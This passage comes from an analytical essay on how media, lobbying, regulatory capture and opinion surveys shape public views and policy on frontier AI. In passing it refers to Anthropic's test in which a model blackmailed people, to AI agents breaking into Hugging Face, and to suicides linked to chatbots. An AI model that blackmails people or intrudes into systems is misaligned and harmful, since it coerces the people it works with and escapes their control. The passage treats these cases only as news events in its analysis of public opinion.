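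Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated across a short list of issues, such as foreign policy and civil rights, rather than across 100 people. They don't show that the voters who read most about crime were the ones who worried about it, or whether the coverage or the concern came first. Editors may have followed their readers' concerns, or editors and readers may both have been reacting to the Vietnam War and the riots of that year.

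McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations didn't prove their hypothesis. They still thought media influence was the most likely explanation, because few voters see a national campaign firsthand and because other studies had found that journalists and their audiences disagree about what is newsworthy. This argument is weaker for problems that people experience directly, since a family with a son in Vietnam, for example, knew the war mattered without reading about it in a newspaper.

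The direction of causation was still in dispute a decade later, according to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), by Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder. They altered the newscasts that volunteers watched over several days, and those who saw more stories about a problem generally came to rate it as more important.

Agenda-setting theory fits frontier AI better than it fits the Vietnam War, since hardly anyone can observe a dangerous capability for themselves. The agenda also has limited room, so a week of headlines about extinction could push out a story about a biased hiring system even if every headline were accurate.

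Sources also compete over framing, presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out more than others. In an experiment by Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997), people who watched a news report that framed a Ku Klux Klan rally as a free speech issue were more tolerant of the rally than people whose report framed it as a threat to public order. A developer could likewise describe export controls on chips as a safety measure or as a way to stay ahead of China, and both descriptions might be true. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how their field moved closer to framing as researchers began to study which attributes of an issue the news emphasizes.

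Framing is harder to test in politics than in a laboratory, because opponents can reply with their own frames. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) complained that research on framing by lobbyists gave no clear prediction of why one side's frame would stick when the other side could counter it.

### Making news cheap to write

Oscar Gandy's *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982) explains how sources get onto the agenda by offering journalists or officials an "information subsidy", which is free, ready-made material that makes the source's account easier to use. McCombs and Shaw noted that a newspaper used only about 15% of the material available to it on a given day, so a story that needs little work has an advantage.

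A developer's launch announcement, with its charts and quotable claims, is an information subsidy. So is CivAI's web page about the blackmail test, which saves a reporter from reading the system card. Even accurate material can affect what the public learns, because a reporter who spends the afternoon on it has less time for stories that come without prepared material.

W. Lance Bennett (1990) proposed that journalists also "index" the range of opinion in the news to the range among officials. He studied how the *New York Times* covered US funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s, and found that critical opinion became scarcer in the paper when opposition in Congress weakened. If the main parties agreed that the United States must race China to build better AI, critics of the race would get little coverage, however good their arguments. Advocacy groups therefore have a reason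 to win over a legislator before they approach the press, because reporters who would ignore a small campaign may report the same claim when a senator makes it.

### Three accounts of lobbying

Lobbying could work as an exchange in which companies give legislators campaign money in return for votes. Hall and Deardorff reviewed the research on this theory and judged the evidence for vote-buying mixed at best. Neither side can enforce such a deal. The sums also look too small. Thomas Stratmann's study of US farm bills implied that farm groups bought votes with extra contributions of only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Groups also tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, and legislators make time for public interest groups that have no money to offer.

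An AI firm that worked this way would give money to undecided legislators around the time of a vote. The objection that such sums are small is weaker now than it was in 2006, because super PACs have since emerged. These US political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A legislator might well change a vote to keep a super PAC from spending to support an opponent.

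David Austen-Smith and John Wright (1992) treated lobbying as a way to persuade legislators with information. In their model, as the economist Eric Rasmusen describes it, a legislator must decide which of two policies will win him re-election. Two opposing lobbyists try to influence him, and they can pay to learn more than he knows. Austen-Smith and Wright concluded that he makes better decisions on average with lobbying than without it, and is more likely to decide correctly when the issue matters more to a group.

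Sloof (1997), in *Competitive lobbying for a legislator's vote*, found that an earlier analysis was incomplete and that higher stakes can make a legislator less likely to reach the right decision. His corrected version still showed that often only one of two competing groups lobbies, typically the one that starts at a disadvantage, and that the favoured group lobbies mainly to counteract its rival. If the same holds for AI policy, an AI firm would concentrate on undecided lawmakers, lobby hardest when a strict bill looked likely to pass, and lobby relatively little when lawmakers already leaned its way.

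Neither account explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their strongest supporters. Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about more issues than their offices have time for, so lobbyists help their allies get more done by supplying research, drafting amendments and reporting how other members are likely to vote.

How much a firm's help increases a legislative office's work on AI depends on the form of the help. Suppose the office has 100 hours of staff time a month and spends 20 of them on AI. If the firm takes over 20 hours of the office's work and the office divides the time it saves in the usual proportions, it will spend only 4 more hours on AI and 16 more on other issues. If the firm instead offers an hour of help on AI for every hour the office spends on it, and the office keeps up its own 20 hours, the total work on AI doubles to 40 hours.

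Hall and Deardorff compare this second arrangement to a matching grant and think it is closer to how lobbying works. The offer may even pull staff away from other issues. They also expect lobbyists to favour the most committed allies, who divert less of the help to other uses, and allies who can achieve the most with it, such as committee leaders.

On this account, an AI firm would send draft text and its experts to lawmakers who already share its aims, and would rarely bother with opponents. Advocacy groups can do the same without spending money on elections. In the Lords debate on a moratorium, Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support, which looks like an example. Ellis and Groll, in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, add that policymakers can deliberately induce such help, so a close working relationship doesn't show that the lobbyist started it.

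Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds. They expect this when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is fairly uncommon, because most legislators' positions on most issues are hard to change. It may be more common with AI, since many lawmakers have only recently had to take a position. Persuasion could matter more in the early years of AI policy, while helping allies could matter more once lawmakers have settled views.

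A legislator who accepts help from an allied lobbyist can honestly deny having sold out, because the lobbyist only helped with something the legislator already wanted to do. But groups with money can provide much more help than groups without, so their issues get more of the legislature's attention. Hall and Deardorff conclude that representation can suffer even when no representative has acted corruptly.

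### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The idea goes back largely to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

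Stigler argued that industries seek rules rather than cash because new firms would enter the industry to share the cash, whereas rules can keep them out. His main example was trucking, which had begun to take business from the railways by 1930. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the 48 states, weight limits for trucks were looser where farmers had more trucks and where the railways specialised in long hauls, which trucks threatened less.

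The weight limits on trucks were also looser where the roads were better. Stigler included road quality because the public would worry about heavy trucks damaging poor roads, so part of the pattern fits a public-interest explanation too.

For AI, the equivalent would be a licence to train frontier models that requires tests start-ups can't afford. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would mostly leave AI to long-standing general law on fraud, injury and contracts. But the risk of capture isn't enough to support this conclusion, because large companies might also prefer no new rules.

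Stigler's claim was too sweeping, and even a retrospective on ProMarket, which is published by a University of Chicago centre named after him, says so. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine's effectiveness far better than small ones can, and the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell up.

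The theory is also hard to refute, because it would fit both an AI law that burdened small developers and one that exempted them. Stigler noticed that small firms gain influence when politicians, rather than markets, allocate the benefits. For example, the smallest US oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%.

#### Too much information

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how a party can gain control of a regulatory decision through the volume and technical complexity of what it submits. By law, US agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and nothing requires companies to keep theirs short. Public interest groups run out of money or expertise and drop out, so the agency's staff then hear mostly from the industry.

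Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist and nobody set out to overwhelm them. She developed the argument from rules on pollution and toxic substances, but frontier AI is technical enough for its regulation to be vulnerable too. She proposes, among other remedies, that judges defer less to an agency when only one side participated vigorously in making the rule.

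Useful disclosure can also overwhelm a regulator. If every developer sent a 120-page system card for every model, the regulator would have more information but might struggle to find the pages that mattered.

#### Thinking like the industry

Engstrom (2013) contrasts the older account of capture with "cultural" capture, in which officials come to think like the industry. James Kwak's (2014) chapter on cultural capture and the financial crisis identifies three ways this can happen: regulators see people in the industry as part of their own group, regard them as having higher status, or move in the same social circles. Government AI institutes need people who understand frontier models, and many such people have worked for developers or have friends who do.

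An official may agree with a developer because the developer made a good argument. To establish cultural capture, a researcher would therefore have to show that officials' views follow their social ties more closely than the evidence they have.

#### What counts as proof

Kwak's chapter appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who thought that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. Under their standard, someone who alleges it must:

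1. Say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can challenge.
2. Show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A rule that suits industry is therefore not evidence of capture by itself. Suppose OpenAI asks for compulsory safety tests and Congress requires them. If the public needed those tests anyway, the allegation of capture fails at the second step, even if OpenAI lobbied heavily and gains a great deal. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023) reports that businesses and their associations sent 52% of the 303 responses to a consultation on the EU's AI Act. That figure is evidence of industry activity, which helps with the third step, but it doesn't show whether the law got worse.

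The requirement of intent conflicts with Wagner's theory. If developers overwhelm a regulator by accident, the public may be just as badly off, but Carpenter and Moss wouldn't count it as capture. Their standard is more useful for accusing a company than for finding weaknesses in the regulatory system.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where it still does some good. Evidence of weak capture is a reason to repair a rule rather than abolish it. Their book covers industries that get rules weakened or removed. Stigler's theory largely neglects this kind of influence, which may be the greater danger where developers oppose regulation.

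Goanta and colleagues use "capture" more broadly, to include capture by special interest groups as well as by industry. They worry that the loudest voices in both the AI safety and AI ethics movements could steer regulation towards views that most researchers in the field don't hold. The narrower definition wouldn't cover advocacy groups that did this, though the result could be equally bad.

### Allies with different motives

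Bruce Yandle (1983), who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, observed that moral campaigners can support the same rule as people who profit from it. His example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists favour it because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the two groups don't need to communicate with each other.

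Existential-risk groups and large developers could form such a coalition to support a licensing requirement for frontier AI. The groups would want fewer dangerous models, and the developers would want fewer rivals. People who believe in open software and companies that profit from freely available models could likewise form a coalition to oppose the requirement.

Yandle's theory is a poor reason to dismiss the Baptists. A licence may reduce risk even if it enriches OpenAI, just as Sunday closing may reduce drunkenness even if it enriches bootleggers. The theory is more useful for predicting which version of a rule companies will support. A developer that wants protection from rivals will probably favour rules that impose high fixed costs, which large firms can absorb, and resist heavy liability for its own models. Campaigners who ignore such details could win a law that helps their corporate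 allies more than it improves safety.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. looks at how experts advise decision-makers. He imagines a visitor asking where to eat. An issue advocate recommends one restaurant, which narrows the choice, while an honest broker provides a guide to all of them and lets the visitor decide.

An advocacy group that tells lawmakers only about a moratorium is an issue advocate. An honest broker would also explain licensing, liability, compulsory disclosure and the case for doing nothing, along with the likely effects of each. Jack Clark was an issue advocate at the 2025 House hearing when he went from describing the blackmail test to presenting Anthropic's requests. Pielke considers advocacy legitimate and objects mainly to experts who present it as neutral science. A researcher who claims that test results prove the need for a pause has left out a judgement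 about how much risk is acceptable.

Nobody can list every option, though, and whoever compiles the list can leave out an unwelcome one. Pielke suggests a committee with varied views will usually be a better honest broker than one person.

### Promises, warnings and criti-hype

Sociologists such as Harro van Lente study how expectations about a technology affect its development. A bold promise attracts money, which pays for researchers, who then have to deliver something. Competitors join in because they fear falling behind. The promise can partly fulfil itself this way, even if little evidence supported it at first.

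Warnings about AI can attract money and attention to it. If a researcher warns that AI will soon be able to design weapons, governments may fund safety research, but they may also fund the weapons, and investors may conclude that the technology works.

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Such critics accept a company's inflated account of its product but present the promised benefits as dangers. He thought *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media, exaggerated the power of technology companies to control their users. Criti-hype can also distract people from duller problems that already exist.

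The obvious objection is that the idea makes any warning count as hype. A warning about a powerful technology has to say that the technology is powerful, so a true warning looks the same as an inflated one. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb might be possible. The letter drew attention to the technology and helped start US government funding for the research, but its warning was also correct.

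Vinsel's idea is more useful as a criticism of how people support their claims. It applies to critics who repeat a developer's forecast without checking it, but not to those who have tested the model or found independent evidence. The common accusation that AI firms' warnings are marketing needs the same check, claim by claim.

### What could prove the theories wrong

A determined reader can fit most of these theories to almost any story about AI policy, so it helps to decide beforehand what evidence would count against them.

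| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | People rate an AI risk as more important after news coverage of it increases | Concern rises before the coverage, or doesn't respond to it |
| Framing | Different true accounts of a policy lead to different levels of support, even after people hear both sides | The difference disappears once people hear both sides |
| Information subsidy | Sources that supply ready-made material get more coverage than equally newsworthy sources that don't | Both get similar coverage |
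| Indexing | Outside critics appear less often when officials agree | They appear just as often |
| Lobbying as exchange | Money goes to undecided lawmakers, whose votes then change | Money goes to allies, and votes stay the same |
| Lobbying as persuasion | Firms concentrate on undecided lawmakers, especially when losing | Firms spend most of their time with strong allies |
| Lobbying as help for allies | Allies do more work on AI after firms help them | Allies do no more than before |
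| Stigler's theory | Established developers seek rules that keep rivals out | They consistently oppose such rules |
| Information capture | Public interest groups drop out as submissions grow longer and more technical, and rules shift towards industry | The groups keep taking part, or rules don't shift when they leave |
| Cultural capture | Officials with close ties to developers agree with them more than colleagues with the same evidence do | Ties make no difference |
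| Bootleggers and Baptists | Firms back the versions of campaigners' rules that hurt rivals most | Firms back versions that give them no advantage |
| Criti-hype | Critics repeat developers' claims unchecked, and their warnings bring the technology more money | Critics rely on independent evidence, or funding doesn't respond |

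## Surveys: what people believe, and whom they trust on AI

Surveys are the best evidence of what the public believes about AI, though they rarely show where those beliefs came from. Most also ask about "AI" in general, so one person may answer with a chatbot in mind and another with a self-driving lorry. This makes the figures only a rough guide to opinion on frontier models.

### Concern and support for regulation

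The Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions, has asked Americans much the same question since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Seventy-one percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024.

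Many people also say they worry about extinction when a pollster raises it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The wording "could potentially" makes it easy to agree, since even someone who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably be somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

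A survey of 2,140 Americans by the AP-NORC polling centre in late September 2026 found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

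Most Americans also want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Democrats favored regulation more than Republicans did, but 58% of Republicans also said the government had done too little.

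In *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found more concern than excitement about AI across 25 countries. Support for regulation is also widespread. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested whether that support holds when people must choose between competing aims. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" On average, respondents in all seven countries agreed.

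Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose one proposal from each pair of invented ones. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

Safety mattered most. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, or roughly 56% against 44%. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. Unlike respondents overall, Brazilians slightly preferred companies to regulate themselves, and the Chinese preference for safety was small enough that it could be due to chance.

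Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which makes the 12-point gap in the conjoint experiment look modest. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Quinnipiac's respondents only had to accept or reject one idea, while people in the experiment also had to consider who would regulate and where. But politicians who take the 86% as a demand for safety whatever the tradeoffs are probably reading too much into it.

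### Worried, but about other things first

Many people who worry about AI worry more about other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to demand action on AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but that people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

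The Argument, a US magazine, found a similar gap among American voters in 2026. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter thought humanity could go extinct but didn't rank AI as an important issue. Those views can be consistent if the voters think extinction is unlikely, far off or beyond their control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

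People also tend to expect the harm to fall on others. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans, 49% rated AI as highly risky for society, but only 24% rated it as highly risky for themselves (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). This could partly explain why so many people worry about AI but so few make it a priority.

AI's rank among issues seems to have risen in 2026, at least in the United States. In a survey that Gizmodo reported in April, AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues, but it had grown in importance more than any other issue over the past year and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of people wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though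 it still came behind inflation and the economy.

In a 15-country survey by the research firm Public First, just over a third of the 18,000 respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026). That is much higher than The Argument's 6%, but the two results don't contradict each other. Respondents who look five years ahead have more reason to choose a fast-changing technology, and people who can name only two issues will leave out many things they care about. AI will also rank lower on a list that has separate entries for inflation, petrol prices and child care than on one that combines them as "the cost of living".

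### Whom people trust

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust in them, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Europeans and Americans were less distrustful in Seismic's 2025 survey, where 42% thought developers didn't have the public's interests at heart and 33% thought they did. The questions differ, so the gap in results isn't evidence that trust fell between the two surveys.

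Americans also seem well aware that AI developers have a stake in what they tell the public. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May. Large majorities thought AI companies' motives for encouraging people to use AI included gaining power and replacing workers. Smaller majorities thought they included scientific and medical progress.

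Knowing this should help people discount a company's claims, but those who distrust a developer so much that they ignore everything it says will also miss its admissions of danger.

Trust in governments isn't much higher. In the same CBS survey, two-thirds of Americans thought US government policy certainly or probably wouldn't ensure appropriate use of AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported by Labow, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Across the 25 countries that Pew surveyed, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, according to IT-Online. Trust in the EU was higher, at 54% across the nine member states in the survey.

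Navigator found that people most trusted independent experts, outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. That is encouraging for academics and third-party evaluators, but the result depends heavily on the word "independent", since almost anyone would prefer an independent expert to one with a stake in the answer. An advocacy group may consider itself independent while a developer sees it as a campaigner that has to satisfy its donors, and a respondent who has never heard of either can't judge who is right. Trust in scientists also varies. Eom and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, even though both parties' supporters saw similar levels of risk in AI.

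Trusting an institution to regulate AI is also different from believing what it says. A person might want Congress to write the rules but rely on Anthropic for the facts. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, so a person's support for strict rules is not good evidence that they disbelieve the companies.

### What people have heard and what they know

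Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in July 2026 said they had seen AI-related news at least weekly in the past month. Annenberg found that 76% of respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with only 53% of those who hadn't used it in the past month. People in other countries have heard less. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing, according to HispanicAd (2025).

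*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a global study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. About half of respondents said they didn't feel they understood AI, yet three in five said they could use it effectively. These answers are self-assessments, not tests of knowledge, but they could both be accurate, since people can use a technology without understanding how it works.

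Eom and colleagues came closer to a test by asking whether people agreed with statements about AI "hallucinations", meaning false information that a model makes up. Their results can be scored like an exam:

| Statement | Correct answer | Gave it | Neither agreed nor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong | Agree | 74% | 20% |
| AI may give a wrong answer when asked for a fact | Agree | 66% | 25% |
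| An AI connected to the internet never makes things up | Disagree | 68% | 24% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI always tells the truth | Disagree | 51% | 31% |
| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | Disagree | 49% | 36% |

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but many are unsure why. More than half said they had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, so many could have learned about these mistakes firsthand rather than from a company or a campaign. The scores on the first two statements may slightly overstate what people know, because people tend to agree with survey statements.

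People learn much less about dangerous capabilities from personal experience, because safeguards hide them from ordinary users. Researchers could test what people know about frontier AI by asking whether the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment happened at a real company, or whether developers choose which safety results to publish. They would learn more about the effects of developers and advocacy groups from these questions than from asking again whether people are worried.

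### Forecasts that can be scored

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

Two of the questions used a measure from METR, which tests AI models. METR gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. The institute asked when a model would reach a horizon of eight hours, and what the longest horizon would be by the end of 2026.

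| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year a model reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median forecast for the whole year was already too low, with more than seven months to go. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were only slightly higher, though the record had not yet passed them.

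The public's two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours by the end of December means doubling in a little over eight months. At that pace, a model would reach 8 hours, about 1.4 more doublings, around the end of 2027. The public's median answer was 2037, which implies that progress would slow to about a tenth of that pace or less. Experts expected a much milder slowdown. These are medians, so perhaps no single respondent gave both answers, but they suggest that people find it easier to predict the next few months than to follow a trend for several years.

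But people don't always expect AI to progress slowly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that the median American in 2023 expected sentient AI, meaning AI with the capacity for good and bad experiences, in five years. Someone could expect sentient AI by 2028 and AI that can do eight-hour software tasks in 2037, but that would be odd. It seems likelier that many people don't have a settled timeline and work out an answer when asked.

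#### The gap with experts

The public expects AI to have a smaller impact than experts do, and is less optimistic about its effects. The institute asked people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The public's average was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. Only 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

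On average, the public expects less of AI than experts do and likes it less. This counts against the idea that people are worried mainly because they believe exaggerated claims about AI's power, though averages can't rule out that hype has frightened some individuals.

The German study *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. Each person rated 15 scenarios from a set of 71. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

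Experts are a useful standard for forecasts but a weaker one for values. A researcher may know better than a truck driver how soon trucks will drive themselves, but not how bad it would be to lose a job to one. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that experts and the public were both highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information, but the public worried more about job loss. Experts also have interests of their own, since many build AI for a living. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) sensibly separates employees of AI companies from academic economists and policy researchers.

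Even a careful panel's forecasts can be misreported. According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on an earlier panel question after readers pointed out that it had confused predictions about what the panel would later judge with predictions about what would happen. The same distinction applies to its question about when human-level AI will arrive. The experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists.

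### How wording changes the answer

Surveys have asked Americans different questions about stopping AI, and the results vary. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few of 2,051 adults thought AI should be stopped completely, though many wanted it to slow down. In the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans.

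The surveys asked about different policies, so their results are less contradictory than they look. CBS described a permanent end to all AI, Quinnipiac a temporary halt for powerful systems, and Anthis and colleagues a ban on something that didn't yet exist. A person could oppose the first and support the other two. An advocacy group that wants a moratorium will naturally quote the 63%, and a developer that opposes one will prefer the CBS result.

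Survey results on excitement also depend on wording. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* puts excitement at an average of 52% across 30 countries, whereas Pew's figure for Americans is 9%. National differences probably explain some of the gap, but so does the question. Pew counts people as excited only if their excitement outweighs their concern, while a question about excitement alone also counts many people with mixed feelings.

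Surveys can also affect answers by explaining the subject first. Eom and colleagues told people that some AI could replace humans for many tasks and had military and police uses, and 49% then rated AI as highly risky for society. Later they described generative AI as a tool for "unique and original creations", and the corresponding figure was 40%. The descriptions may well have contributed to the difference, although generative AI is also a narrower subject and the report labels the top answers on the two scales differently.

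Lists of policies encourage people to choose something. When Verasight showed people seven options for AI policy, only 8.7% said they would ask policymakers to do nothing. The most popular option, chosen by 40%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans. Many respondents had probably never thought about such a dividend before they saw it on the list.

### Who paid for the poll

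A sponsor's interest doesn't always change a poll's results. Navigator, which publishes advice on political messaging as well as polls, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. Annenberg, a university centre, found that 68% thought government had done too little. The two questions differ slightly, but there is no sign that Navigator, which has more interest in persuasion, inflated its result.

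Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked. The 2023 survey on smarter-than-human AI came from the Sentience Institute, which studies the moral status of AI and other minds. It asked about banning sentient AI, which 69% supported, and giving it legal rights, which 38% supported. Most pollsters would have asked about jobs or privacy instead. The sample was nationally representative and the answers may be sincere, but the survey can't show that Americans would have raised the subject themselves.

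Sponsors also decide what to emphasise. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that AI had low salience in Seismic's survey, but when the Seismic Foundation announced the survey in July 2025, it said concern about AI was "on the edge of breaking through to the mainstream". Both statements can be true, because respondents connected AI with problems they cared about. But a journalist who read only the announcement would probably have missed AI's low ranking.

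Companies can also choose which survey results to publish. In autumn 2025 Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google and introduced the published results as "some of the findings". The phrase is routine and doesn't prove that Google held back anything embarrassing. Still, a sponsor that controls what is released can, like Milgrom's salesman, report only its best observations, and readers can't tell what was left out just because a respected polling firm ran the survey.

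The German government's press office also paid for a telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses the results. People who had looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the planned EU rules. Support for legal requirements depended more on political leanings and on whether people thought the planned rules were adequate. So people can hold a firm view on regulation without having learned much about it, and their support alone doesn't show that they know what a rule would do.

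### Why a rise after a campaign proves little

The only sharp rise in Pew's figures came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 38% to 52%. Campaigners could easily claim credit for the rise, because in those months the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, and the Center for AI Safety released a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

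But ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022, and over the same months millions of people tried it and the press covered it heavily. Some would have started worrying about their jobs or their children's homework without hearing of the letter. To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparison group that experienced everything except the campaign, and a national poll doesn't have one.

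Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% in Pew's surveys since then, through three more years of warnings. The warnings may still have had an effect. They may have kept concern from falling as people became more used to AI, or industry advertising may have offset their effect.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the famous letters, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Seismic takes this as evidence that concrete harms engage the public better than extinction does. It may be right, but its argument has the same weakness as the campaigners' claim, because both rely on one thing happening after another. People can also worry about extinction without searching for it.

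Small changes between polls may be due to chance. Support for regulation in Navigator's polls rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about four points, so the rise is probably real. It has many possible causes, including AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, public warnings by departing employees and a midterm election campaign. Some views hardly changed despite these events. In Quinnipiac's polls, about the same share of Americans in September as in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

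Annenberg used a stronger method, interviewing 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer. The share saying government had done too little on AI rose by 2.5 points across the full samples, which is small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, which is too large a change to be chance. Following the same people rules out the possibility that the second sample simply contained more opponents, but it doesn't show whether they changed their minds because of a campaign, an electricity bill or nearby construction.

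Campaigns can also follow public opinion. An advocacy group has good reason to spend more when people are already becoming worried, because they will be more receptive to its message. Concern would then rise along with spending even if the advertisements persuaded nobody. Researchers can avoid this problem with survey experiments, in which they choose at random who sees a message.

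## Experiments: what messages about AI do to people's views

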